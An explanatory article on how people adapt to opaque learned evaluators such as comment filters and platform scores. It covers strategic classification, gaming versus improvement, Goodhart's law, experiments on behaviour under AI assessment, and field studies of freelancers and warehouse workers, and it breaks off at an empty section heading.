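# How People Adapt to Opaque Learned Evaluators

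## What is an opaque learned evaluator, and what does adapting to one involve?

Many websites pass readers' comments through a learned evaluator, which is a model trained on data to score, classify or rank what people do or produce. Suppose a man comments on a newspaper article about adoption, describing his own experience and mentioning that he is gay. The site rejects the comment. The notice cites the community standards but does not say which sentence broke them. He can give up, or he can guess what triggered the filter, change it and try again. It might have been the topic, a single word, the length, or a sarcastic line near the end.

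The man is imaginary, but the filter resembles Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It scores how toxic a short text is on a scale from 0 to 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. They add that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, though the likely replacements share several of its faults. *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation* (2020) describes how moderation systems usually don't explain their decisions, leaving the people they punish to work out the reason and how to do better.

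Hiring screens, credit scores and language models that grade people's writing have the same structure. The evaluator's output for a piece of work is its score, even if that output is only "accept" or "reject". A "higher" score here means a more favourable one, so a comment with a lower toxicity figure has a higher score. True quality is whatever the score ought to measure, as someone would judge it without consulting the model. That notion is awkward for something as contested as rudeness, but the distinction between score and true quality is hard to do without, because the two can differ before anyone adapts. For example, Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotators who labelled the training data used a looser scheme, in which either property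 was enough.

An evaluator is opaque when the people it judges cannot inspect its criteria. *How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in machine learning, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the character and scale of the algorithms themselves. For the people being judged, the important distinction is between a secret rule and a rule too complex to read. Publishing a lender's one-page secret scorecard would end the opacity, but publishing a neural network's millions of weights would leave people understanding little more about its criteria than before.

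Perspective API was opaque in both ways. Its model was too complex to read, and Jigsaw left simple facts out of the documentation, including that the system scored only the first 501 characters of a text. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers or a change log. When researchers ran a standard collection of test prompts through a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A writer who had learned the old version's rule would have had to learn a new one.

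Organisations often defend secrecy as a protection against manipulation. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, doubt that it protects much, since information leaks and outsiders can often infer a classifier from its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies a theoretical model in which people cannot see the current classifier and react to a weighted average of earlier ones. It finds that hiding the classifier can multiply the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes. The typical case may be very different, so secrecy may still help in practice, but decision-makers can't assume that it is the safe default.

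People also differ in how much they know about the evaluator, and the evidence compares four states of knowledge. With no feedback, the man knows only that a model will read his comment. With verdicts only, he learns after each attempt whether the site posted it. The site could also explain a decision, for instance by telling him that the comment would have passed without its third sentence. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, which names a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Finally, the site could show him every feature and its weight, which would make the evaluator a transparent rule.

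### The cheapest route to a better score

Adaptation is any change in behaviour or judgment that people make because of an evaluator. The standard theory of it, strategic classification, begins with the whole rule in view. Hardt and colleagues set it up as a game between two players. A "Jury" publishes a classifier. A "Contestant" with features x₀ looks at the classifier and may change those features to x before the decision, at a cost that depends on how far x lies from x₀. The Contestant picks the x that maximises

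r · h(x) − c(x, x₀),

where h(x) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, r is what acceptance is worth, and c is the cost of moving. Hardt and colleagues count acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, which amounts to r = 2. A person whom the classifier already accepts stays put. A person facing rejection looks for the cheapest point that the classifier would accept, goes there if the trip costs less than 2, and otherwise does nothing.

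How the person moves depends on the shape of the rule and on how the effort required grows with the size of the move. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) mainly studies people who misjudge the rule's weights, but it also solves the case of a linear rule where effort equals the squared distance moved. The successful move that takes the least effort then goes straight to the boundary between rejection and acceptance, at a right angle to it, and stops there.

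Suppose a comment filter scores writers on courtesy, which is how fairly they treat the people they answer, and on clean vocabulary, which is how well they avoid words that often turn up in rude comments. Courtesy has a weight of 0.8 and vocabulary 0.6. A writer who starts at (5, 5) scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, and the threshold is 8. Because the squares of the weights add up to 1, this one-point gap in the score equals a distance of one. She needs to change courtesy by a and vocabulary by b so that 0.8a + 0.6b = 1, with a² + b² as small as possible. The answer is a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, which takes her to (5.8, 5.6). Her score is then 4.64 + 3.36 = 8, and a² + b² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.

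Changing courtesy alone would have required a rise of 1.25, at a cost of 1.56. Changing vocabulary alone would have required a rise of 1.67, at a cost of 2.78, which is more than acceptance is worth to her. Cost grows with the square of the change, so each further step along one feature costs more than the last, and spreading the change across both features costs less. A writer who starts below about 6.59 is more than √2 from the boundary and leaves the comment as it is.

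If courtesy really makes a comment better, while clean vocabulary only tends to accompany good comments, then the 64% of the writer's effort that went into courtesy improved the comment. The other 36% went into clean vocabulary, which raised the score without improving the comment.

### Gaming and improvement

Adaptation is improvement if it raises the score by raising true quality, and gaming if it raises the score without raising true quality. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines the two causally. A person's response is improvement if it causes a positive change in the target variable, which is what the evaluator tries to predict, and gaming if it changes the prediction but not the target. Telling them apart requires answering the counterfactual question of what this person's true quality would have been if they had changed their features in this way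 from where they started. The evaluator's accuracy on past data does not answer this question, because a feature can predict quality very well without causing it. The writer at (5.8, 5.6) did some of each in a single revision, and she may not know which changes improved her writing and which only raised her score.

Gaming in this sense need not be dishonest. Hardt and colleagues use the word for methods that break no rule. Their example is parents who learn that the number of books at home predicts success at school and fill the attic with books nobody reads. The man with the adoption comment is a harder case. If he deletes the words "I am gay" and the comment is posted, he has raised his score without making the comment more courteous, since nothing in it was discourteous. By this definition he gamed the filter, though most people would blame the filter.

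The original model, by Hardt and colleagues, does not account for genuine improvement. It judges the Jury's decisions against the Contestant's features before any change, so accepting someone who has really become better counts as an error. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) traces the shift to modelling people who can genuinely improve to a 2019 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan. Later models mostly give each person two sets of features, true and observable. In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026), for example, improvement raises both, while gaming raises only the observable ones.

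Whether people improve or game the evaluator depends largely on how much effort each takes, and the figure of 36% is less solid than it looks. Ebrahimi and colleagues also solve the case where some features take more effort to change than others. If avoiding suspicious words takes the writer half as much effort as an equal change in courtesy, their formula puts 53% of her effort into vocabulary. If effort grows in proportion to the change, and not with its square, she puts all of it into the feature with the best return. That feature is courtesy when both take equal effort, but vocabulary when it takes half as much, so the same writer facing the same rule can switch from only improving to only gaming. Theorists can therefore predict either outcome depending on the effort they assume each change takes, and for real people that effort is mostly unknown.

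The designer also has some influence over whether people improve or game the classifier. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) compares a standard classifier with one whose training accounts for some people responding by improving. On all five datasets, the second produced a higher rate of real improvement among those who responded. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* cites earlier proofs that classifier design alone cannot remove the incentive to game when gaming is easier than improving. These findings are compatible, since a better design can raise the rate of improvement and still leave a lot of gaming.

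Field data rarely separate the two. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments by comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off. Users whose comments were automatically deleted broke the rules less afterward. They also commented less, but that effect faded sooner. However, the study measured rule-breaking by the number of later comments that moderation hid or deleted, so a user who had learned to rephrase the same insult to avoid detection would also have appeared to break the rules less.

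Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, face the same difficulty with 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit. They class people as compliant if they neither sharply reduce their posting nor keep being moderated, so a skilful evader would count as compliant. They note that earlier work leaves it unclear whether people who keep posting after an explained removal have accepted the norm or found a way round it. Some people do evade moderation. *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation* cites a study of Instagram users who learned the moderation criteria and deliberately got past them to share material promoting eating disorders. Distinguishing acceptance from evasion requires someone to judge the comments independently of the filter. Experimenters, including those who study people writing for a toxicity filter, can collect such judgments, but platform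 logs seldom contain them.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry here is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its original form, the law is that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it to control what people do. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies this form to learned scores. Hardt and colleagues quote a more popular version, in which a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes the public's goal. In the example, the regularity is the link between clean vocabulary and good comments. That link held while nobody had a reason to watch their vocabulary because of the filter.

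However, "collapse" can be too strong a word. Hennessy and Goodhart study people who gain from every extra point of predicted score and incur a quadratic cost to shift their features. With weights of 0.8 and 0.6, and a cost of half the squared change, each person shifts the features by those amounts, and everybody's score rises by 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 point. An analyst who knows this can subtract one point from every score and predict as well as before, but each person has incurred a cost of 0.5 and gained nothing. This correction requires everyone to have the same, known costs. If some people can shift a feature more easily than others, the score partly measures that ease, and no single correction removes the effect.

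A similar repair works for an accept-or-reject rule, but it is harsher. Suppose a designer wants to admit only writers whose unaltered comments score above 8. With r = 2, the designer can set the threshold at about 9.41. Reaching it then takes more effort than acceptance is worth for writers who start below 8, while those who start above 8 still reach it. But writers who start between 8 and 9.41 must alter their comments to be admitted, even though they already met the designer's standard, and writers just below 8 lose their reason to become more courteous.

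Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, find a similar drift in a model of lenders and borrowers who keep adjusting to each other. The lenders tend to become strict, which leaves the borrowers worse off. Faster retraining can allow gaming by unqualified borrowers to prevail.

### Why this bears on oversight

Oversight is people's ability to notice and correct an AI system's errors using their own judgment. Commenters and loan applicants adapt to learned evaluators, and so do people whose judgments train and check AI systems, such as annotators who label examples, raters who compare language models' answers, and reviewers who can overrule automated decisions. When a model also scores their work, they have the same reasons to adapt as the writer at (5, 5). A rater who shifts her labels to agree with an evaluator raises her score, but her labels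 then provide less independent information about whether the evaluator is right.

Something similar has already happened with machines in both roles. Developers used Perspective API's scores to filter the text that language models learn from, and researchers then used the same scores to grade the finished models. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this hid the API's errors, because a model that had inherited them did well on the test. A human judge is a useful check on such a loop only while her standard comes from somewhere other than the evaluator. If she internalises the evaluator's standard, meaning that she adopts it as her own and keeps it when no score is at stake, the check weakens even if nobody cheats.

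Adapting to an evaluator can also help people correct it. When the man finds that his adoption comment is posted once he removes the words "I am gay", he has discovered an error in the filter that its makers needed a deliberate test to find. He can report the error, as long as he still thinks his original comment was fine.

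## What do people do when they know only that an AI will judge them?

People can adapt to an evaluator before receiving any verdict from it, because they already have ideas about what machines value. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had taken game-based recruitment tests sold by the company Equalture. Equalture had not said whether a human or an algorithm would assess them. The applicants tended to suspect an algorithm, and those who suspected it more strongly reported adjusting their behaviour more. The correlation was weak (0.12), and a survey like this cannot show that the suspicion caused the adjustment.

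At least three things could cause people to behave differently when they know only that an AI will judge them. They may hold beliefs about the machine's criteria and try to meet them. They may feel less social pressure, because a machine will not think badly of them. Or they may believe that the machine can predict what they will do, and choose with that prediction in mind. An employer can correct mistaken beliefs about the criteria by describing them, but this would not make people feel more social pressure from a machine.

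An experiment that compares an AI judge with a human one may change three things at once: people's beliefs about the criteria, the social pressure they feel, and their belief in the judge's ability to predict. To isolate beliefs about criteria, researchers have to keep the AI judge and change what people believe about it. To isolate social pressure, they can publish the rule, so that nobody has to guess it, and change only who applies it. To isolate belief in prediction, they need a task with no criteria to satisfy and a random device to compare with the AI.

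### Beliefs about what machines value

Most of the evidence on criteria comes from Goergen and colleagues, who ran twelve studies with 13,342 participants. They found an "AI assessment effect": people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect an AI to assess them than when they expect a human. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and read that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. They were told nothing about the task. They then rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" on a 7-point scale. Analytical ratings averaged 6.00 among people who expected an AI and 5.59 among those who expected a person, while intuitive ratings averaged 4.20 and 4.82. Both gaps are a little over 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals' answers vary), a moderate effect.

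The effect is smaller when the self-description has consequences. In another study, 1,789 people ranked four analytical and four intuitive attributes by how well each described them, knowing that the ranking would decide whether they could join a research pool. The ranks of the analytical attributes add up to 10 if they take the top four places, and to 18 if the two kinds rank equally high overall. The median sum was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to judge the ranking and 18 for people who expected a person.

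Goergen and colleagues also posted two versions of a job advertisement for an event planner on Upwork, a freelancing site. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), averaging 4.41 for the AI-assessed job and 4.02 for the human-assessed one. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. A study of 1,166 people from a representative US sample found a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. The gap was larger among younger people, but it didn't depend detectably on how much people knew about AI or how they felt about it.

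Participants believed that an AI puts analytical qualities first. In the college study, they rated this emphasis at 5.79 out of 7 for the AI and 4.19 for the human. In a statistical analysis, the belief accounted for 0.30 points of the 0.41-point analytical gap. But belief and behaviour could be correlated for other reasons, so Goergen and colleagues ran two experiments that changed the belief. In the first, before ranking their attributes, some participants had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. Their median sum was 20, the same as for people facing a human, while people who faced the algorithm without this exercise had a median of 18. In the second, participants wrote down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition. They then presented themselves as less analytical than people facing a human did.

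These two experiments have weaknesses. The writing exercise put people off. In the first experiment, 196 participants dropped out of the reconsidering group, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups, so those who stayed may have been unusual. In a pretest, the exercise removed only a little over half of the difference in beliefs, yet in the main experiment the difference in behaviour disappeared completely. Some participants may have read the exercise as a hint about what the researchers wanted. Social pressure can't easily explain the results, though, because an algorithm judged both the people who wrote down reasons and those who did not.

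Another study measured how far people move from their ordinary self-description by including a group with no assessor. That group's average rating of how analytical they were was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human and 5.85 for people facing an AI. People therefore adjusted for both, but more than twice as much for the AI. In exploratory analyses, people facing an AI also rated themselves lower than people facing a human did on creativity, risk-taking, effort, and ethical and social considerations.

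Goergen and colleagues then considered an employer who hires everyone with an analytical rating above 6. They calculate that 27% of participants would be hired only if an AI assessed them. This figure comes from questionnaire answers and a threshold the researchers chose, though other thresholds gave similar patterns. Some people would also cross the threshold if they answered twice for the same assessor, so the switch to an AI probably doesn't explain the whole 27%. A higher threshold, like Hennessy and Goodhart's one-point correction, would cancel only the average shift, not the advantage of applicants who exaggerate more than others.

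Most of this adaptation looks like attempted gaming, because people don't become more analytical by describing themselves that way. The attempt may not even work. No real evaluator scored the self-descriptions for analytical content, and one that rewarded warmth or intuition would give these people lower scores for presenting themselves as analytical.

### Working for a machine

Describing oneself differently takes little effort, so work is a harder test. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit participants, to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures of daily life. Everyone knew that the grader would look for captions that were interesting, effortful and accurate, but about half expected a human grader and the rest expected ChatGPT. The grader used GPT-4o, the most advanced ChatGPT model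 when the experiment ran in November 2024. Much stronger models have appeared since, so people's expectations of an AI grader may have changed.

People who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions submitted an average of 251 characters and took 85 seconds per caption, compared with 229 characters and 94 seconds for people who expected a human. They also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% for people who expected a human, which Almog and colleagues treat as a sign that more of them used external tools, including chatbots. The pasting accounts for the time saved, since the two groups took about equally long on captions with pasted text and on captions without it.

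Captions written for ChatGPT were worse than their length would predict, but graders disagreed about whether they were worse overall. ChatGPT and three graduate students each graded all the captions from 0 to 9, regardless of which grader the writer had expected. ChatGPT gave lower grades to the captions written for ChatGPT (6.05 against 6.32), while the students gave them slightly higher grades (5.07 against 4.97). Part of this disagreement comes from length, since an extra 100 characters raised the students' grades by about one point and ChatGPT's by about half a point. The 22 extra characters in the captions written for ChatGPT should have added about 0.22 points to the students' grades and 0.11 to ChatGPT's, but the students' grades rose by only 0.10 and ChatGPT's fell by 0.27. Almog and colleagues estimate that quality at equal length was lower by 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation,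 depending on who graded and how.

That comparison needs care, because people also responded to the AI grader by writing more. An employer who values long captions might be content with the switch. People also seem to have guessed poorly about what the graders wanted. Almog and colleagues suspect that those who expected a human kept their captions short because they thought a human would prefer it, but the students rewarded length more than ChatGPT did. The people who wrote for ChatGPT got lower grades from it than the people who had not written for it.

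The bonus scheme rules out the explanation that people wrote worse captions because they expected ChatGPT to be lenient. A caption earned a dollar if it ranked in the top 30% for its picture among those judged by the same type of evaluator. A lenient grader raises everyone's grades, so the ranking stays the same and 30% of captions still win. Expecting generous grades could have led people to make less effort if the dollar had instead required a fixed grade, such as 7 out of 10.

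Even with relative bonuses, people could still believe that ChatGPT is a noisy grader whose grades depend only loosely on quality. Improving a caption is less likely to move it up such a grader's ranking, so careful work does less to raise the expected bonus.

Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, found that people expect an AI to be worse than human evaluators at identifying effective messages. Their 1,491 volunteers wrote messages asking for donations to a food bank, and expected either a group of people or an AI to judge the messages. Some volunteers were paid one cent for each point their message earned out of 100, and $10 if it was among the 20 best. Among unpaid volunteers, those facing the AI rated their evaluator's ability to identify effective messages 0.61 standard deviations lower than those facing people did.

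The effect on their work was in the same direction as in the captioning experiment, but less general. AI evaluation cut paid volunteers' average writing time by about 23 seconds, from roughly 336, but the evidence for this difference was marginal. Among unpaid volunteers the cut was about 7 seconds, which could easily be chance. The effect was clearer among those who gave food shortages a lower priority when asked beforehand. They spent 36 seconds less on the message without pay and 40 seconds less with it. When they were unpaid, human raters also scored their messages about 3.5 points lower out of 100. Volunteers who cared more about food shortages showed no detectable response to AI evaluation. Captioning images doesn't serve a cause, so the captioners may have resembled the less committed volunteers.

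Abel and colleagues also tested whether beliefs about the criteria were responsible. They told one unpaid group that the AI would judge how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable each message was. This group was about 20 percentage points more likely than the ordinary AI group to expect a reward for emotional language and anecdotes, but it did not rate the AI as more effective or spend more time writing.

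This result need not contradict that of Goergen and colleagues, whose participants changed their behaviour when their beliefs about the criteria changed, because the two experiments measured different things. Beliefs about the criteria may affect which qualities people emphasise, and doubts about whether a machine can recognise good work may affect how hard they try. Those doubts explain only part of the lost effort. When Abel and colleagues adjusted for perceived effectiveness, the loss of 41 seconds among less committed, unpaid volunteers shrank by about ten seconds.

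### Less social pressure

Some of the remainder may arise because people care less about a machine's approval. Almog and colleagues asked their captioners how happy a high score made them, apart from the money. Answers averaged 4.41 out of 5 for a human grader and 4.09 for ChatGPT. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) likewise attributes its results to a muted emotional response to AI evaluation. The doubled rate of pasting is also consistent with this explanation, since people may expect a human to disapprove of captions that a chatbot wrote. But people would also paste more if they saw no point in careful work for a noisy grader.

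*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025), an experiment on cheating, separates social pressure from guesswork more cleanly. In it, 170 students each drew a numbered card in private and reported the number. A higher report meant a larger possible prize, up to €90. Unknown to the students, 95 of the 100 cards showed a 2, so the researchers could recognise almost any exaggeration. One student in each session won the prize, and an auditor, either a human or a computer program, then decided whether to check the winner's card and whether to cut the payment for a false report. The audit rules were the same for everyone, but some students knew the exact rules and odds, while others knew only that the auditor would decide. The program followed fixed rules, so it was not a learned evaluator, but students who had not seen the rules could not know how it worked.

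When students knew the rules, about 48% exaggerated to the human and 49% to the machine, and by similar amounts, although groups of 40 to 50 people are too small to exclude a modest difference. When the rules were hidden, 47% of the students facing the machine claimed a 6, the highest number, compared with 21% of those facing the human. The share who exaggerated at all did not differ significantly. The human's rule was just as hidden as the machine's, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the gap, though it may encourage all-or-nothing lies because nobody can calculate whether a small lie is safer. A general indifference to machines should also have made a difference when the rules were known. The result therefore suggests that people hold particular beliefs about how an unexplained machine behaves.

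Social pressure seems to matter more when nobody can catch a lie. Protte and Mir Djawadi review earlier experiments in which people reported the outcome of a random draw that no one else had seen, and did so more honestly to a human than to a chatbot. Participants had no criteria to guess and faced no audit, so the most likely cause is the social difference between a person and a program.

In one study, Goergen and colleagues told some participants that an AI would assess the early stages and a human would make the final decision. Those participants presented themselves as less analytical than people facing only an AI, but more analytical than people facing only a human. Adding the human introduced both a person to impress and a second set of criteria, so we can't tell from this study which of the two made the difference.

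The other design comes from a field experiment on 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that the researchers randomly gave applicants a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two, while humans made every hiring decision. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Study finds AI matches humans in conducting job interviews* reports that the AI-led interviews contained more information relevant to hiring and led to more job offers. Applicants may have talked more freely without a human interviewer, but the AI may also have asked better questions. Because humans still judged every applicant, the experiment provides little evidence about how people adapt to a learned evaluator.

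### Believing that the machine has predicted you

People behave differently when they know that their answers will train an AI, or think that an AI has already predicted their choice, even if the AI grades nothing. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied such predictions with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. The participant can take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always contains $1. An AI has supposedly predicted the choice beforehand. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted both boxes. The participant does not know the prediction but knows that the contents can no longer change. Whatever Box B contains, taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking only Box B.

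In the first study, 41% of people gave up a sure dollar and took only Box B when they believed that an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second study, the figures were 45% for the AI and 15% for a random generator, and chatting with the AI first made no real difference. Across the two studies, believing that an AI had made the prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. Giving it up reduced average earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%, depending on the prediction. The AI made no actual predictions, because the researchers had fixed its answers in advance.

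Taking one box can be sensible if a participant treats her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If she thinks the AI is right with probability p, she expects 3p dollars from taking only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − p) = 4 − 3p dollars from taking both, so taking one box pays more only if p is above two thirds. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average. At that level she would expect $1.86 from one box and $2.14 from two, so the average belief is too low to justify taking one box even on this reasoning. People who took one box also did not rate the AI's accuracy significantly higher than people who took both.

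Naito and Shirado conclude that the two groups differ mainly in whether they connect their choice with the prediction. That may well be right, but some participants were probably confused. A few said they took only Box B because they expected the AI to predict the opposite, which would have left the box empty.

The third study comes closer to real evaluators. Its 303 participants read three short stories, one of them about a company that used an AI to predict whether job candidates would go to interviews elsewhere. The company made offers only to candidates the AI predicted would not. It had already made its final decision, so turning down another interview could no longer help. Across the three stories, people gave up the extra opportunity in 26.7% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had made it, and 10.6% when there was no prediction. The effect therefore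 isn't limited to AI, and an experiment that compared only AI with human predictors would have missed most of it.

In the last study, 201 people made the same choice five times and saw the result after each round. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and two boxes for the other half. Box B was always empty for the group predicted to take two, yet 31% of that group still took only Box B in the fifth round. Others in the group switched to taking both boxes, which made the AI's fixed prediction correct more often. Across both groups, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds. This happened because people changed their choices to fit the predictions, but anyone who judged the AI by its record would have thought it was getting better at predicting people.

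## How do people learn a hidden rule from its verdicts?

Once an evaluator returns verdicts, people can test the beliefs they already had about it. They guess which feature of their work matters, change that feature, and use the next verdict to decide whether to keep the guess. The man with the rejected adoption comment might suspect his sarcastic last line, so he rewrites it and resubmits the comment. If the site posts it, he keeps the guess, and if not, he tries another.

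Trial and error of this kind can work, but each verdict covers every feature of a comment at once. Suppose the writer who starts at (5, 5) no longer knows the weights (0.8 for courtesy, 0.6 for clean vocabulary) or the threshold of 8. The filter rejects her first comment, which scores 7. She raises both features to 6, and the filter accepts the new version, which scores 8.4. She cannot tell from the verdict whether it was accepted because of the change in courtesy, the change in vocabulary or both.

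If she is patient, she can test the changes separately. Raising only courtesy to 6 gives 7.8 and raising only vocabulary gives 7.6, so the filter rejects both versions. She would probably conclude that it requires both changes, but raising courtesy alone to 6.25 would have been enough. The rejections don't show her how close she came. With the scores, she could have avoided this mistake, because the rises from 7 to 7.8 and from 7 to 7.6 are the two weights.

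More features make the problem worse. If a writer can change or leave alone each of ten features, she has 1,024 possible versions of a comment. If the rule is a weighted sum and the site shows exact scores, she can work out all the weights from eleven submissions, the original and one for each change. If the site shows only "accept" or "reject", it could reject all eleven. Some trials are also wasted for reasons that writers are unlikely to guess. For example, a writer who softened a sentence that came after Perspective API's 501-character limit learned nothing about how the API treated such sentences.

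Feedback can also arrive too late for people to match it with its cause. *Who Gets Blamed for the Blackout?* (Hasan and Hasan, 2026) explains that Fiverr, a site where freelancers sell services, calculates a freelancer's response rate as the share of first messages from the previous 90 days that were answered within 24 hours. Suppose a freelancer receives one new inquiry a day and misses five during a blackout. Her rate falls from 100% to about 94% and stays there for nearly three months, however promptly she replies. Fiverr publishes this rule, so she can work out what happened. If a hidden score used a similar window, she would probably credit its recovery to whatever she was trying in the week when the missed messages dropped out. The rule may also change between trials, as Perspective API's did.

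People tend to stop searching for the rule once they succeed. A writer whose comment finally appears has little reason to risk another rejection by undoing half of her changes, so she keeps all of them, including the useless ones. Later successes then seem to confirm the whole set. Rahman (2019) calls a similar pattern "superstitious reactivity" in *Invisible cages*, a dissertation on one of the world's largest online labour markets, where people could never verify whether their actions had contributed to their success.

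### The invisible cage

*The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021), the best-known field study of the problem, draws on more than three years of interviews, archival data and observation as a registered user of a labour platform. Nearly every freelancer there had close to five stars, so the ratings did little to help clients choose. The platform therefore introduced an opaque algorithm to spread the scores out. Rahman uses "invisible cage" to mean control by an evaluation when people cannot predict its criteria or how those criteria will change.

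Rahman's summary for the Marxist Sociology Blog, *opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), reports that some freelancers then saw their scores fall at the end of projects in which they had noticed nothing wrong, while other people's scores rose or stayed the same. Even the highest-rated freelancers could not work out the rule. Those who thought they had worked it out found it hard to confirm, because either the algorithm had changed or other freelancers reported that it worked differently for them. The platform offered no appeal or further information.

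Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others restricted what they did on the platform. Rahman found that the response depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had already fallen. Gaskell summarizes the study in *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*. Among highly rated freelancers who earned much of their income on the platform, those whose score had recently fallen tended to experiment, while those whose score had not fallen restricted their activity to protect it.

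A likely reason is that every experiment puts the current score at risk. A freelancer with an excellent score has more to lose from an unfamiliar kind of project, and less to find out, than one whose score has just dropped. But a freelancer who accepts only safe jobs gets no verdicts on other kinds. If she wrongly believes that short contracts hurt her score and stops taking them, she will never see the evidence against her belief.

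Other freelancers tried to get away from the evaluator. The Marxist Sociology Blog reports that those who depended on the platform and had seen their scores fall tried to persuade clients to deal with them outside it, although the platform could suspend them for doing so. Those who depended less on the platform looked for other sources of work. Both responses are forms of adaptation, but neither is gaming or improvement, because they aren't aimed at the score.

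Interviews and records of this kind show which responses occurred and how people explained them. They can't show how often experimenting helped, because nobody outside the platform knew the true rule. The platform may not even have used a learned evaluator, since a secret formula written by hand would have looked the same from outside and been about as hard for the freelancers to learn.

### Freelancers and warehouse workers

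Freelancers interviewed in 2025 were no better at explaining their scores. Hasan and Hasan spoke to 30 people in Bangladesh who worked through platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork, and identified 149 incidents in the interviews. In 36 of these, a freelancer's ranking fell or a platform restricted an account. The freelancers blamed 27 of the 36 on opaque platform rules, without connecting them to any specific event. Hasan and Hasan point out that someone who lost ranking after a power cut might never link the two.

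Clients make the cause even harder to identify, because they also evaluate freelancers. Power cuts, internet failures, illness and similar breakdowns led to 21 lasting losses, and 17 of these came through a client who left, hired someone else or gave a bad rating. A freelancer who stops getting work has to work out whether clients or the algorithm caused it, usually without seeing the judgments of either. One participant believed that Fiverr pushes inactive profiles far down its rankings. Ten described taking low-paid work to stay active or earn ratings. That may have been sensible, but if the belief about inactivity is wrong, some of them accepted low pay to follow a rule that doesn't exist.

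Upwork acknowledges in its marketplace transparency report that customers in 2025 often found its scores, reviews and badges hard to interpret, and that these signals did not consistently reflect true performance. It says it is rebuilding the system in 2026 to make clearer what counts as good work.

Amazon warehouse workers have had more success. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) interviewed 16 of them and followed three of their online communities. The workers' main score is their "rate", the number of tasks they complete per hour, which a tracking system calculates largely from barcode scans. Amazon did not always explain the system to new workers, so they began by guessing. One assumed the computer tracked everything she did. When she moved to a job delivering empty containers, she noticed that managers no longer scanned her badge, asked about it, and learned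 that they entered this work by hand. Others searched online communities for answers or asked for tips on raising their rate.

Many workers found methods that worked. A worker shelving ten copies of the same book is supposed to scan each copy, shelve it and scan the shelf before starting the next. One man scans a single copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then shelves the whole pile, so the system records ten very fast placements. Another worker prints the barcodes for items and their locations and scans them without walking to each shelf. Some people log out for five minutes when the system assigns them a slow route, so that it gives the route to somebody else. Logging out this way is plainly gaming, since it raises one person's rate at a colleague's expense.

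Warehouse workers avoid most of the obstacles that the freelancers faced. The rule is simple, and a screen shows the rate in real time, so workers can try something and see how the rate changes. Managers can also explain or correct a record, although workers complained that some were unfair. But the rate is a calculation rather than the output of a learned evaluator, so this case shows only that people are good at finding tricks when they have quick, numerical feedback on a stable rule. Even then, some tricks fail, and one interviewee had friends whom Amazon fired immediately for sitting in the break room while clocked in.

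### Folk theories and gossip

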